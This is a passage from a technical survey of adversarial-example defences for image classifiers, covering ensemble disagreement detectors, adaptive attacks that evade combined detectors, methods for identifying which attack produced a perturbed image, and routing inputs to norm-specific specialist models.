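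The ensemble flagged 4.6% of clean pictures and hardly more of those altered by the oblivious Carlini-Wagner attack. The attack changed the label about half the time, and the ensemble missed roughly nine in ten of these successful attacks. It also flagged 39.2% of pictures with harmless random noise, so a threshold that works on clean test pictures could cause many more false alarms with a poor camera.

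### Members that know different classes

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, create disagreement by giving each member a different set of classes. Their "specialists" are trained on only some of the classes and on no attacked pictures.

Abbasi and Gagné first attack 500 training pictures from each class with FGSM and count the wrong labels, which tend to fall into a few classes. For each original class, they group the most common wrong labels until the group covers at least 80% of the mistakes. The remaining classes, including the original one, form a second group. Ten classes therefore give 20 groups, each with its own specialist. A generalist that covers all ten classes brings the total to 21 members, which is why they call the design "specialists+1".

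Exactly 11 of the 21 networks can vote for any given class. If all 11 vote for it, the ensemble averages only their probabilities, so its confidence stays high. If no class gets all 11 of its possible votes, the ensemble averages all 21 networks. The leading class then has at most 10 votes, and its confidence is at most about 10/21, or 48%, provided the networks voting for other classes give it almost no probability. In *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020) use this gap in confidence to justify a fixed confidence threshold of 50% for every dataset.

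One dissenting vote is enough to reject a picture, so the ensemble can reject many clean ones. If each of the 11 relevant networks were independently wrong on 2% of clean pictures, at least one would be wrong on 20% of them. Real networks often make the same mistakes, so the share rejected should be lower, but Abbasi and Gagné found that some clean CIFAR-10 pictures lost confidence. When attacks were transferred from another network, the ensemble's confidence was below 50% on most of the pictures it misclassified.

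Abbasi and colleagues argue that an attacker will struggle to win every vote, but the attacker doesn't need every vote. Suppose the attacker wants an airplane labelled "bird", a common mistake. At least one specialist covers airplanes but not birds, so it can't vote for "bird". "Bird" still wins if all 11 networks that cover birds vote for it. Abbasi and colleagues also argue that the specialists' gradients lead towards different wrong classes. This may hinder an attacker who only tries to lower confidence in "airplane", but an attacker can instead target "bird" and push all 11 networks towards it.

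### Correcting a picture before flagging it

Two ensembles from the Georgia Institute of Technology try to recover the right label and flag a picture only if they can't. *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Chow, Wei and colleagues, 2019) protects a single target network with two denoisers, networks trained to remove different kinds of random noise. The target network labels a cleaned copy from each denoiser, and the defence flags the picture if the two labels differ. The full system adds verifiers, independently trained classifiers that label the cleaned pictures, and averages the verifiers' probabilities.

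On average across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, the denoisers alone led to the right label on 37% of attacked pictures and flagged another 37%. They also flagged 6.6% of clean pictures. Ten verifiers alone labelled 89% of attacked pictures correctly and flagged none. The full system labelled 93% correctly and flagged 2%, so almost all its success came from correcting pictures rather than from detecting disagreement. However, the test used just 100 pictures, and the attacker computed every perturbation on the undefended target network, so the verifiers were tested only on transferred attacks.

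*Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the threshold matters. It compares a network's probabilities for an ImageNet picture with those for three altered copies, one smoothed and two slightly rotated. The score is the sum of absolute differences in probability, which ranges from 0 to 2.

| Threshold | Attacked pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
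|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.6% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 84.3% | 10% |
| 1.693 | 80.6% | 3.6% |

The 96.6% figure alone makes this detector look better than it is. The 1.693 threshold gives the fewest false alarms, but Wei and colleagues needed attacked images to choose it, so it may not suit a new attack.

### When the members agree

Disagreement among the members helps detect an attack only when the attack fools some of them but not others, or fools them in different ways. A weak attack may fool none of a set of robust members, which then agree on the right label, so the defender misses the attack but it does no harm. A strong attack may fool all of them in the same way, and the defender then accepts a wrong label.

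More robust members may leave less disagreement to detect. Two members are certain to disagree only when exactly one is right. This happened less than half as often in Bui and colleagues' robust pair as in the weaker ADP pair. When both are wrong, they disagree only if they choose different labels, and an attacker can try to prevent that by pushing both towards the same wrong label.

Bagnall and colleagues tested an attacker who tried to raise both the classification loss and the members' agreement. When the attacker gave the two goals equal weight, the white-box basic iterative attack on CIFAR-10 raised an alarm on only 7.9% of pictures, down from 48.8%. However, the members often agreed on the correct label, so the share of pictures with a wrong label and no alarm fell from 50% to 37%. With a weight of 0.27 on agreement, the ensemble flagged 27.1% of pictures, and the share of undetected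 errors rose back to about 49%. The attacker can therefore avoid many alarms with little or no reduction in undetected errors. These members had no adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show how robust members would behave.

### The case against combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked, using an optimisation attack similar to Carlini-Wagner that searches for small l2 changes. They drew 100 random test pictures per dataset and kept those the model labelled correctly.

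He and colleagues first attacked feature squeezing, which runs one classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It flags the picture if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few, so the two should complement each other. Feature squeezing had a reported detection accuracy of 99.74% on a mix of clean and attacked pictures, but the attackers in that test didn't know about the defence. Because colour reduction provides no useful gradient, He and colleagues optimised against the original and smoothed versions, then kept the results that also passed the full check.

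They next attacked specialists+1 on MNIST by choosing a random wrong digit for each picture and adding up the losses of every network that could output that digit. All those networks voted for it, so the ensemble had the highest possible confidence in the wrong answer.

The third combination joined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately. One looked at the picture itself, another at the classifier's inner layers, and the third at how unusual the values in its last hidden layer were. An alarm from any of them was enough to reject a picture. If D(x) is the highest of the three detectors' scores, with a positive score meaning an alarm, and F(x) is the classifier's set of class scores, He and colleagues added an "attacked" class with the score

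(D(x) + 1) · max F(x)

When any detector flags the input, this score is higher than every ordinary class score, assuming the highest of those is positive. An attack that gives a wrong ordinary class the highest score therefore fools the classifier and all three detectors at once.

The table gives the average l2 size of the successful perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 baselines differ because the defences used different classifiers.

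| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and specialists+1 succeeded on every picture. The combinations forced the attacker to make larger changes, but evading all three detectors together took only a slightly larger change than evading the strongest one alone. One reason is that attacks transferred between detectors. Pictures designed to evade the inner-layer detector also evaded the last-layer detector 92% of the time and the picture-based one 51% of the time. Attacks on the last-layer detector transferred much less often, evading the other two only 18% and 21% of the time.

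Beating the whole feature-squeezing system on CIFAR-10 took a smaller change than beating colour reduction alone, which took 0.945. If the classifier gives similar probabilities to all three versions of an adversarial picture, the version with fewer colours almost certainly fools it too, so 0.945 can't have been the smallest change needed. These figures are upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

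He and colleagues call all these changes small, but that description fits some better than others. An l2 size of 4.76 on MNIST equals switching about 23 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The l2 size of 0.601 for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 is also above the bound of 0.5 that Maini and colleagues used, so the system might keep some accuracy within that bound. The size of 0.18 for the three detectors is well below that bound.

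*ATHENA* (2020) suggests that two or three weak defences are too few, but that the members of a large and varied set may complement each other. Each of its members is trained on a differently transformed version of the data. The suggestion is reasonable when attackers don't know about the defence, but having many members isn't enough by itself, since specialists+1 already had 21.

### Training the detector against attacks on itself

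The detectors that He and colleagues defeated hadn't been trained on attacks designed to evade them. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, add this training in a method called RADAR. The detector is a single network, not an ensemble, and the classifier it protects stays unchanged. During training, an attacker tries to fool the classifier without triggering the detector, and the detector learns from the results.

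Following the gradients of both goals at once can fail because the gradients may point in different directions. Lapid and colleagues therefore use two attacks from earlier work by Bryniarski and colleagues. Selective PGD follows only the gradient of whichever goal the attacker hasn't yet achieved. Orthogonal PGD removes from each step the part along the other goal's gradient, so that progress on one goal doesn't undo progress on the other.

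Before RADAR training, the detectors caught ordinary PGD almost perfectly. But orthogonal PGD with an l-infinity bound of 16/255 fooled both the classifier and the detector on an average of 84% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 98% of pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, when the detector's false-alarm rate was 5%. After training, orthogonal PGD's success rate was 1% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. Lapid and colleagues also found that the detectors worked well with classifiers that weren't used in their training.

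These results come from Lapid and colleagues' own attacks. Detection generally improved as the allowed perturbation grew, which suggests that the attacks were too weak. An attacker with a larger bound can still use any perturbation that fits a smaller one, so the attacks must have missed some perturbations that would have worked. They also stopped making progress after a few steps. Lapid and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but gradient masking would have the same effect. Gradient-free attacks would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

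A defender could try similar training on an ensemble by generating pictures on which the members agree on a wrong label, then training the members to disagree or to give the correct label. RADAR's results don't show whether this would work.

### How many alarms are real attacks

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real attacks. In general, if r is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

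r·d / ( r·d + (1 − r)·f )

The published detectors do worse at the same attack rate. Bagnall and colleagues report 68.1% detection and 4.6% false alarms for white-box Carlini-Wagner attacks, so about 0.15% of alarms would be real attacks. RADAR was tested at a 5% false-alarm rate, at which even perfect detection would mean only 0.2% of alarms were real attacks.

A detector that catches 95% of attacks can wrongly flag only about 1 clean input in 10,500 if half its alarms are to be real. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so such a detector would be expected to raise about one false alarm on the whole set, which is too few to measure the rate reliably.

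A defender who can link inputs to their senders can compare how often each user triggers an alarm. A decision-based attacker may send thousands of altered copies of one picture, and a user who triggers an alarm on 500 of 1,000 inputs stands out clearly when honest users average ten. This comparison doesn't help against an attacker who prepares the perturbation on a surrogate model and submits a single picture.

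## Identifying the attack from the input

After an alarm, the defender knows that someone may have changed a picture, but not how. The defender has to identify the attack to choose among the three specialists. Systems such as PROTECTOR and ReLATE+, which choose a model for each input, also depend on identifying the attack.

### Why attacks leave traces and the clean picture hides them

Each attack algorithm shapes the perturbation differently. An FGSM perturbation consists almost entirely of +ε and −ε. Some of PGD's smaller steps cancel out, so under the same l-infinity bound many values end up between the two limits. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which minimise the change, leave a fainter perturbation. A patch attack changes only a small square, and a universal attack adds the same pattern to every picture.

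The defender sees only the sum of the clean image and the perturbation. The grey image with brightnesses 100, 150 and 200 becomes (108, 142, 208) after the perturbation (+8, −8, +8). Anyone who knew the clean values would see the FGSM pattern. Without them, (108, 142, 208) could also be a clean image, or the result of an attacker with an l1 bound raising the first pixel of (88, 142, 208) by 20.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, which helps the defender distinguish the perturbation from the photograph, but the perturbation is still faint. If a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 steps, their variance is 3,600. An FGSM perturbation of 8 steps has a variance of 64, or 1.8% of the photograph's variance.

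Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, point out that two very different attacks with the same bound could produce much the same perturbation, so it wasn't obvious in advance that different algorithms would leave different traces. To test this, they attacked pictures from ten ImageNet classes with FGSM, l-infinity PGD, l2 PGD, a universal patch and the Square attack, a black-box method based on random search. They used four sizes of every attack except the patch and counted each size as a separate class, which made 17 attack classes.

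Different attacks leave different traces, but a network has trouble separating them from the picture. A ResNet50 trained on the true perturbations classified 99.4% of them correctly. The same network trained on the attacked pictures averaged only 54.8%, compared with about 6% for random guessing, and its accuracy varied widely across four training runs.

### Subtracting an estimate of the clean picture

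A defender who could reconstruct the clean picture would only have to subtract it from the attacked one. Nicholson and Emanuele tried this with ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and tends to remove part of the perturbation with it. If x′ is the attacked picture, the estimated perturbation, or residual, is

r = x′ − JPEG(x′)

A network trained on these residuals identified 85.05% of the attacks. Accuracy depended heavily on the reconstruction method. With compressed sensing, which rebuilds a picture from a random sample of its pixels, the network identified only 55.4%, about the same as with no reconstruction.

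Most of the errors involved small perturbations, and l2 PGD was harder to identify than the l-infinity attacks. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four more l2 sizes, all between 0.1 and 0.4, accuracy fell to 72.1% with JPEG residuals but only to 97.2% with the true perturbations. Some of these errors may be harmless to a defender with specialists, because the defender would still choose the l2 specialist after mistaking one size of l2 PGD for another.

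A network can also learn the reconstruction. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, call their method REDRL. It works in four steps:

1. A reconstruction network G takes the attacked picture and produces an estimate of the clean one. Training penalises differences between the two, pixel by pixel.
2. Two further penalties apply if the estimate produces different features inside a standard image network, or if a classifier trained on clean pictures gives it a different label from the original.
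3. The system subtracts the estimate from the attacked picture to get the residual, r = x′ − G(x′).
4. A ResNet-18 receives the residual together with the attacked picture, and names one of five attacks or answers "clean".

All the parts train together on the loss

L_attack + 0.01 · L_pixel + 0.1 · L_feature + L_label

where L_attack is the loss for naming the wrong attack. G therefore learns to leave in the residual whatever helps to identify the attack, so the residual isn't purely an estimate of the perturbation. G also has no shortcut connections from input to output, because these would let the perturbation pass straight into the reconstruction and vanish from the residual.

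Souri and colleagues computed the attacks on four network architectures for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images. The l-infinity bounds were 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. The table gives the percentage of each class that the ResNet-18 identified correctly. In the "true" columns, it received the real perturbation instead of the residual.

| Class | CIFAR-10, picture only | CIFAR-10, residual | CIFAR-10, true | Tiny ImageNet, picture only | Tiny ImageNet, residual | Tiny ImageNet, true |
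|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| PGD | 73.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 88.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| DeepFool | 56.2 | 97.4 | 99.9 | 53.2 | 75.3 | 64.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, l2 | 73.4 | 96.6 | 98.6 | 28.0 | 66.3 | 96.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, l-infinity | 33.4 | 74.1 | 71.6 | 24.2 | 57.7 | 92.7 |
| Patch | 58.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| All | 57.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 59.4 | 85.5 | 95.7 |

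On CIFAR-10, the residual was as useful as the true perturbation for identifying the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, it was ten points worse. Souri and colleagues attribute this partly to the more varied images and partly to less accurate classifiers in the second step.

The 85.5% also combines high accuracy on some classes with much lower accuracy on others. REDRL identified PGD, patches and clean pictures almost perfectly, but averaged only 66% on DeepFool and the two Carlini-Wagner attacks, compared with 84% for the true perturbation. The higher figure for DeepFool with the residual isn't a real advantage, since a classifier can improve on one class by predicting it more often while doing worse on similar classes. The hard classes matter to a defender who uses specialists, because the two Carlini-Wagner attacks need different ones.

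G is also useful without the attack classifier. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet50 labelled 2.1% of PGD-attacked pictures correctly before G reconstructed them and 90.9% afterwards, with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 0.3% to only 37.8%. A defender who can repair pictures as well as G did on CIFAR-10 may not need to identify the attack, but the attackers in these tests didn't know about G.

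### Thirteen attacks of unequal difficulty

Accuracy falls when there are more attacks to choose from. *PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset of over 180,000 attacked ImageNet pictures, made using 13 attacks on three ordinary pre-trained networks. Its system resembles REDRL, but the reconstruction network combines convolutions, which capture local patterns, with attention, which links distant parts of a picture.

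Given both the attacked picture and the estimated perturbation, the classifier identified the attack 80.14% of the time. A DenseNet121 given only the attacked picture reached 73.20%, so the estimated perturbation added about seven percentage points, far less than in the experiments with REDRL and JPEG. Using only the estimated perturbation gave 78.87%.

Four of the 13 classes are Gaussian noise, blur, salt-and-pepper noise (which turns scattered pixels black or white) and reduced contrast. These don't follow a model's gradient, and each has an obvious pattern, so the system identified them almost perfectly. Assuming its accuracy on those four was close to 100%, it averaged about 71% on the other nine. It mostly confused DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NewtonFool (another gradient-based attack that makes small changes) with one another. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were also among REDRL's hard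 classes.

Identification accuracy also depended heavily on the size of the perturbation, rising for FGSM from 74.9% at a bound of 2/255 to 94.5% at 16/255. Attacks that fool the model with small perturbations, which are harder to see, are therefore also harder to identify.

Ambati and colleagues also grouped the attacks into gradient-based, decision-based and universal families. Their system named the family correctly 84.72% of the time, but the DenseNet121 did almost as well from the picture alone, at 84.21%. Blur and the two kinds of noise are classed as decision-based in the paper's text but as gradient-based in its table of attacks. A defender could not choose a specialist from the family alone, because the gradient-based family includes both l-infinity PGD and l2 Carlini-Wagner.

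Their most encouraging result for a defender concerns attacks on different models. They trained the system on attacks against one network and tested it on attacks against each of the three, with these accuracies in percent:

| Trained on attacks against | Tested on ResNet50 | Tested on DenseNet121 | Tested on InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 73.6 | 69.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 67.4 |
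| InceptionV3 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 73.1 |

Changing the attacked network lowered the identifier's score by two to seven points. The DenseNet121 given only the images lost up to 20 points in the same test, so subtracting the reconstruction seems to help the identifier detect traces that don't depend on the attacked model. A defender needs to detect such traces when the attacker uses an unknown surrogate model.

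However, all three networks were undefended. Nicholson and Emanuele, and Souri and colleagues, also attacked undefended networks. Attacks that search for the smallest successful change, such as DeepFool, have to make larger changes to fool an adversarially trained model. Their traces may then be less like those in the training data, though perhaps easier to see. A defender with robust specialists would need to train the identifier on attacks against those specialists.

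### Recovering the settings and the attacked model

*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) was an early attempt to identify more than the attack algorithm. Its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also distinguished the attacked models and some attack settings, such as whether DeepFool's overshoot past the boundary between labels was set to 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0. These values are so widely spaced that distinguishing them is a fairly easy test.

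Which evidence to use depends on what the defender wants to know. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) compared a network that takes the image itself as input with one that takes only co-occurrence matrices. The matrix for each colour channel counts how often a pixel with value i lies next to one with value j. Neighbouring pixels in a clean photograph usually have similar values, so the large counts lie near the matrix's diagonal, and an attack spreads them out.

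The co-occurrence network was better at separating clean pictures, FGSM attacks and PGD attacks, scoring 97.8% compared with 91.9% for the direct network. It was worse at telling whether the attacker had used a ResNet50 or a VGG16, scoring 86.5% compared with 92.5%. It attributed 75% of the faintest FGSM attacks on the VGG16 to the ResNet50. The co-occurrence counts discard each pixel's position, which perhaps removes information about the attacked model while keeping the statistical patterns left by the attack algorithm.

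FGSM took a single step of 1 to 3 out of 255 in these tests, while PGD took at least eight steps of the same sizes. PGD could therefore make much larger changes, and the network may have told the two attacks apart partly by the size of the change.

Goebel and colleagues estimated settings that were missing from the training data by interpolation. For example, if the network gives a probability of 0.5 each to PGD with 8 steps and PGD with 16, the estimate is 12 steps. This worked moderately well for step size. For the number of steps, which was 8, 12 or 16, the best method had a root-mean-square error of 3.42. If the test used the three values equally often, always answering 12 would give an error of 3.27, so the method had learned nothing useful about the number of steps.

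Guo and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt, using three attacks (FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner), five attacked models and 20 settings per attack. They first treated every combination as a separate class. For identifying only the attack and model, which gives 15 classes, their table shows an average accuracy of 97.90% on ImageNet, but their text gives 95.78%. The individual entries in the table average to 97.90%, so the figure in the text is probably a mistake.

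Including the settings brought the number of classes to 300. On ImageNet, a network then correctly identified the attack, model and setting together for 94% of FGSM examples, 63% of PGD examples and 26% of Carlini-Wagner examples. Since it could already identify the attack and the model, the low figures are mostly due to errors in identifying the settings. FGSM's setting is ε, which the network can determine directly from the perturbation. Carlini-Wagner's setting was the confidence required for the wrong answer, which affects the perturbation only indirectly.

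A separate class for every combination also becomes impractical as attacks and models are added. Guo and colleagues' full system, multi-task adversarial attribution (MTAA), instead gives three answers: an attack, a model and a number for the setting. The part that estimates the setting also receives the scores for each attack, because the number means different things for different attacks. The combined loss is

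L_setting / 2σ₁² + L_attack / σ₂² + L_model / σ₃² + log σ₁ + log σ₂ + log σ₃

The system learns each σ along with its other parameters. A large σ reduces the weight of a task that is hard to learn, and the log terms stop the system from giving every task a weight near zero. In a smaller version of the system, adding the three losses without these weights reduced accuracy on the attacked model from 96.0% to 70.8%.

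On ImageNet, MTAA identified the attack 99.78% of the time and the attacked model 97.84% of the time. When Guo and colleagues added clean images as another class, accuracy on the attack was 99.81%. These figures are much higher than those of Ambati and colleagues, but the test was easier because it had only three attacks and the bounds for FGSM and PGD were large, from 10/255 to 200/255. Even the smallest is above the usual 8/255, and the largest lets an attacker change a pixel by 78% of its range.

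MTAA's typical error in estimating the attack's settings was 6.79, measured in steps of 1/255 of the pixel range for FGSM and PGD. That is good for perturbation bounds between 10 and 200, where always guessing the middle value would give an error of about 58. It would be of little use at the usual scale, where a defender might want to tell a bound of 4 from one of 8.

### Unseen, mixed and disguised attacks

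An identifier trained on a fixed list of attacks has to choose from that list even when the attacker uses something else. Ambati and colleagues trained an identifier on some attacks and had it predict the family of others. Its accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three families. This is some evidence that related attacks leave similar traces, but the identifier would still get the family of a new attack wrong about 43% of the time.

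The defender could add an "unknown" answer for inputs on which no known attack scores highly. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest a loss that trains a network to spread its probabilities evenly when an input comes from outside the list, but they didn't test it. A defender with specialists may need to identify only the norm, so a new l2 attack would just need the label "l2". The right test would leave one attack algorithm out of training at a time and check whether the identifier still recovers its norm.

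*SHERLOC* (2026) describes a newer and more general framework for inferring an attacker's properties from observed attacks. According to the paper, earlier methods are typically tailored to particular families of attacks, such as those with norm bounds, and depend on strong assumptions about how the attacker computes the perturbation. The experiments described above largely support this description.

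Mixed attacks pose a different problem because no single attack name is correct. *CARE* (2024) studies attackers who combine several base attacks, such as FGSM and one that changes a few influential pixels, and search for the weights that work best against the target. An identifier for such attacks would have to estimate the weights, or at least report two attacks at once.

An attacker can also disguise one attack as another. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) explains why any fixed detector is vulnerable to an attacker who has a copy of it. If the detector catches 99.9% of attacks, the attacker generates a few thousand, keeps the few that pass and submits only those. The same method works against an identifier, with fewer attempts. REDRL was wrong about 14.5% of the Tiny ImageNet test pictures. At that rate, an attacker with a copy would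 need about seven attempts to find a picture it misidentifies.

The attacker doesn't have to rely on luck, either. If a is the attack to imitate and L_id is the identifier's loss when the correct answer is a, the attacker can look for a perturbation that maximises

L(θ, x + δ, y) − c · L_id(x + δ, a)

within the usual bound. The first term pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, the second pushes the identifier towards the name a, and c balances the two. This needs gradients through the identifier, which REDRL and MTAA provide because they are neural networks. JPEG rounds its values and so gives no useful gradient, but Nicholson and Emanuele mention earlier work that implements it as a neural network.

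If an attacker successfully disguises an l1 attack as an l-infinity attack, the input would reach the l-infinity specialist instead of the l2 one. With the specialists that Maini and colleagues trained, this could cut accuracy by about 30 points.

None of the identification experiments in this section included an attacker who makes one attack look like another. Nicholson and Emanuele acknowledge that they didn't test adaptive attacks, or attacks altered to make identification harder. All the accuracies therefore apply only to attackers who aren't trying to hide their method.

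Fisher and colleagues propose building a large bank of small detectors, each based on the average activity of a few dozen neurons, and picking some at random for each input. The attacker then can't check in advance which ones will be used on a picture. A defender could build a bank of attack identifiers in the same way, but an attacker might still find perturbations that mislead most of them.

### Whether the members' answers reveal the attack

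An ensemble already runs several models on each input, so identifying the attack from their answers would take almost no extra computation. Different attacks might also produce different patterns of errors across the models. For example, an l-infinity perturbation should cause more errors in the l1 specialist than in the l-infinity specialist.

Ciolino, Kalin and Noever (2021), in *Fortify Machine Learning Production Systems*, tried to identify attacks from one model's output. They attacked four pre-trained ImageNet models, leaving out a fifth, a ResNet50, because of a software error. They collected each model's probabilities for the 1,000 classes and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to recognise the attack. They scored it by average precision, which summarises the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right at different thresholds.

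The random forest was 66% accurate at deciding whether an input had been attacked, where guessing gives about 50%, and 37% accurate at naming the attack, where guessing gives 20%. It did best on one version of l-infinity PGD, which had a bound of 0.1, over three times the 0.03 used for FGSM. It may therefore have identified this attack by the size of the perturbation rather than by the algorithm. For FGSM, its l2 counterpart and l2 PGD, about a fifth of the forest's answers were right, which is no better than guessing.

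Ciolino and colleagues also identified which model had been attacked, with about 70% average precision. The probabilities came from the attacked model itself, and models differ in their outputs even on clean pictures, so this result doesn't show that a defender can tell which surrogate an attacker used.

The results may be weak partly because the wrong label depends more on the model than on the attack. Nicholson and Emanuele compared the wrong labels produced by l-infinity PGD and the Square attack on the same model and found very similar distributions. Pictures of a tench, a kind of fish, most often received the same wrong label under both attacks and at both bounds they compared.

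A model's inner layers may be more useful than its output for identifying the attack. Souri and colleagues measured how strongly the parameters in each part of a network contributed to its errors, relative to their usual level. DeepFool mainly affected the early layers, PGD and l2 Carlini-Wagner the final ones, and l-infinity Carlini-Wagner almost all of them. However, these results are averages over a whole test set, and computing them requires a label for each picture, which the defender doesn't reliably have.

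The missing label is also a problem for ensembles. We can roughly estimate how much it matters from the accuracies that Maini and colleagues report, if we assume that the l-infinity and l2 specialists fail independently and that l-infinity and l1 attacks are equally common.

| Outcome | Under an l-infinity attack | Under an l1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only the l-infinity specialist is right | 36% | 9% |
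| Only the l2 specialist is right | 14% | 39% |
| Exactly one is right | 50% | 48% |

If the defender knew that only the l-infinity specialist was right, there would be an 81% probability that the attack was l-infinity. But the defender sees only that the two specialists disagree, which happens almost equally often under both attacks and raises the probability from 50% to just 51%. The members' confidence might help tell the cases apart. An investigator who looks at the picture afterwards can supply the correct label and see which specialist was right, so the pattern of failures may be more useful for investigating an attack than for defending against it. These figures come from attacks on each specialist separately, so an attack on the whole ensemble would give different ones.

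Ensemble members that differ only in their training recipe probably give a weaker signal, because they resist the same perturbation type. Liu and colleagues' MART model scored four points higher than their PGD-trained model under 100-step PGD, but barely higher under Carlini-Wagner. If the models failed independently, a defender would need about 1,250 attacked images with known labels to distinguish a four-point gap from none with reasonable confidence. The gap could therefore help identify the attack used in a long campaign by one attacker, but not the attack behind a single image.

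Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an attack can be identified from the responses of ensemble members trained by different adversarial training methods. The pool that Devvrit and colleagues used would be a good starting point, since it already mixes training methods. An experimenter could attack each CIFAR-10 picture with several algorithms, each in an l-infinity and an l2 version, record every member's probabilities, and train a classifier on them to predict the algorithm and the norm. All versions of a picture should be in the same set, either training or test, so that the classifier can't rely on recognising the picture.

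The result would mean little without several controls:

- **Other ensembles.** Three TRADES models that differ only in their random seeds would show whether mixing recipes adds anything, and three networks without adversarial training would show whether robustness does. A single member would show whether an ensemble is needed.
- **Perturbation size.** Within each norm, the attacks should have the same distribution of sizes. Otherwise, the classifier could separate PGD from Carlini-Wagner by strength alone.
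- **Success.** The experimenter should report accuracy separately for pictures that fooled the ensemble and pictures that didn't, because a strong attack might otherwise stand out only by succeeding more often.
- **The attacked model.** Some attacks should target one member, some the combined answer and some a surrogate. At least one target should appear only in the test set.
- **Harmless changes.** Clean pictures and pictures with random noise of the same size would show how often the classifier blames an attack that never happened.
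- **A rival method.** A system like REDRL, trained on the same attacked pictures, would show whether the members' answers add anything to the residual.

The experimenter should then repeat the test with an attack algorithm the classifier has never seen, and with an attacker who tries to fool the ensemble while making its members' answers resemble those produced by another attack. If the classifier confuses algorithms but identifies the norm correctly, it would still be good enough to choose a specialist. If a classifier that uses only the residual does as well, the defender has no reason to use the members' answers for identification.

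## Sending each input to the model trained for its attack

*Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-stage system called PROTECTOR. A first classifier predicts the perturbation type, and a specialist model trained against that type then labels the image. Only two networks run on each image, however many specialists the defender has. But if the first classifier is wrong, the image may go to a model with almost no defence against the perturbation.

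### Telling the perturbation types apart

Maini, Chen and colleagues prove for a toy task that adversarial examples of different perturbation types follow different distributions. They support this with experiments on several norm-bounded attacks and on common corruptions. *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof of a similar claim for a linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of wᵀx + b.

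For such a classifier, the most harmful perturbation depends only on the class, so each attack shifts every input in the class by the same vector. For class −1 and a bound of ε, the l-infinity attack moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The l2 attack moves the input a distance ε along w, and the l1 attack spends all of ε on the value with the largest weight, wᵢ. The distance between two attacked distributions is then the length of the difference between the two shifts. For d inputs, the distances are:

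- l1 and l-infinity: ε · √(d − 1)
- l1 and l2: ε · √(2 − 2|wᵢ| / ‖w‖₂)
- l2 and l-infinity: ε · √(d + 1 − 2‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂)

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is their Euclidean length. With weights of 6, 3 and 2 and ε = 1, the shifts are (1, 1, 1) for l-infinity, (0.86, 0.43, 0.29) for l2 and (1, 0, 0) for l1. The distance between the l1 and l-infinity shifts is 1.41, between the l1 and l2 shifts 0.53, and between the l2 and l-infinity shifts 0.93.

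A distance above zero is a weak requirement, though. Suppose a pixel's brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 steps, and an attack shifts it by 8. The distributions with and without the attack differ, but the best possible guess at whether the shift took place is right only 53% of the time. Thousands of pixels together give much better evidence, but the proof doesn't establish how much better.

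The proof also uses the same ε for every norm. If the weights are all equal in size and the l2 bound is √d times the l-infinity bound, the two attacks produce the same shift. For CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity bound of 0.03, that would happen at an l2 bound of 1.66. The usual l2 bound is 0.5, well below this, so the l2 shift is smaller but still points in the same direction.

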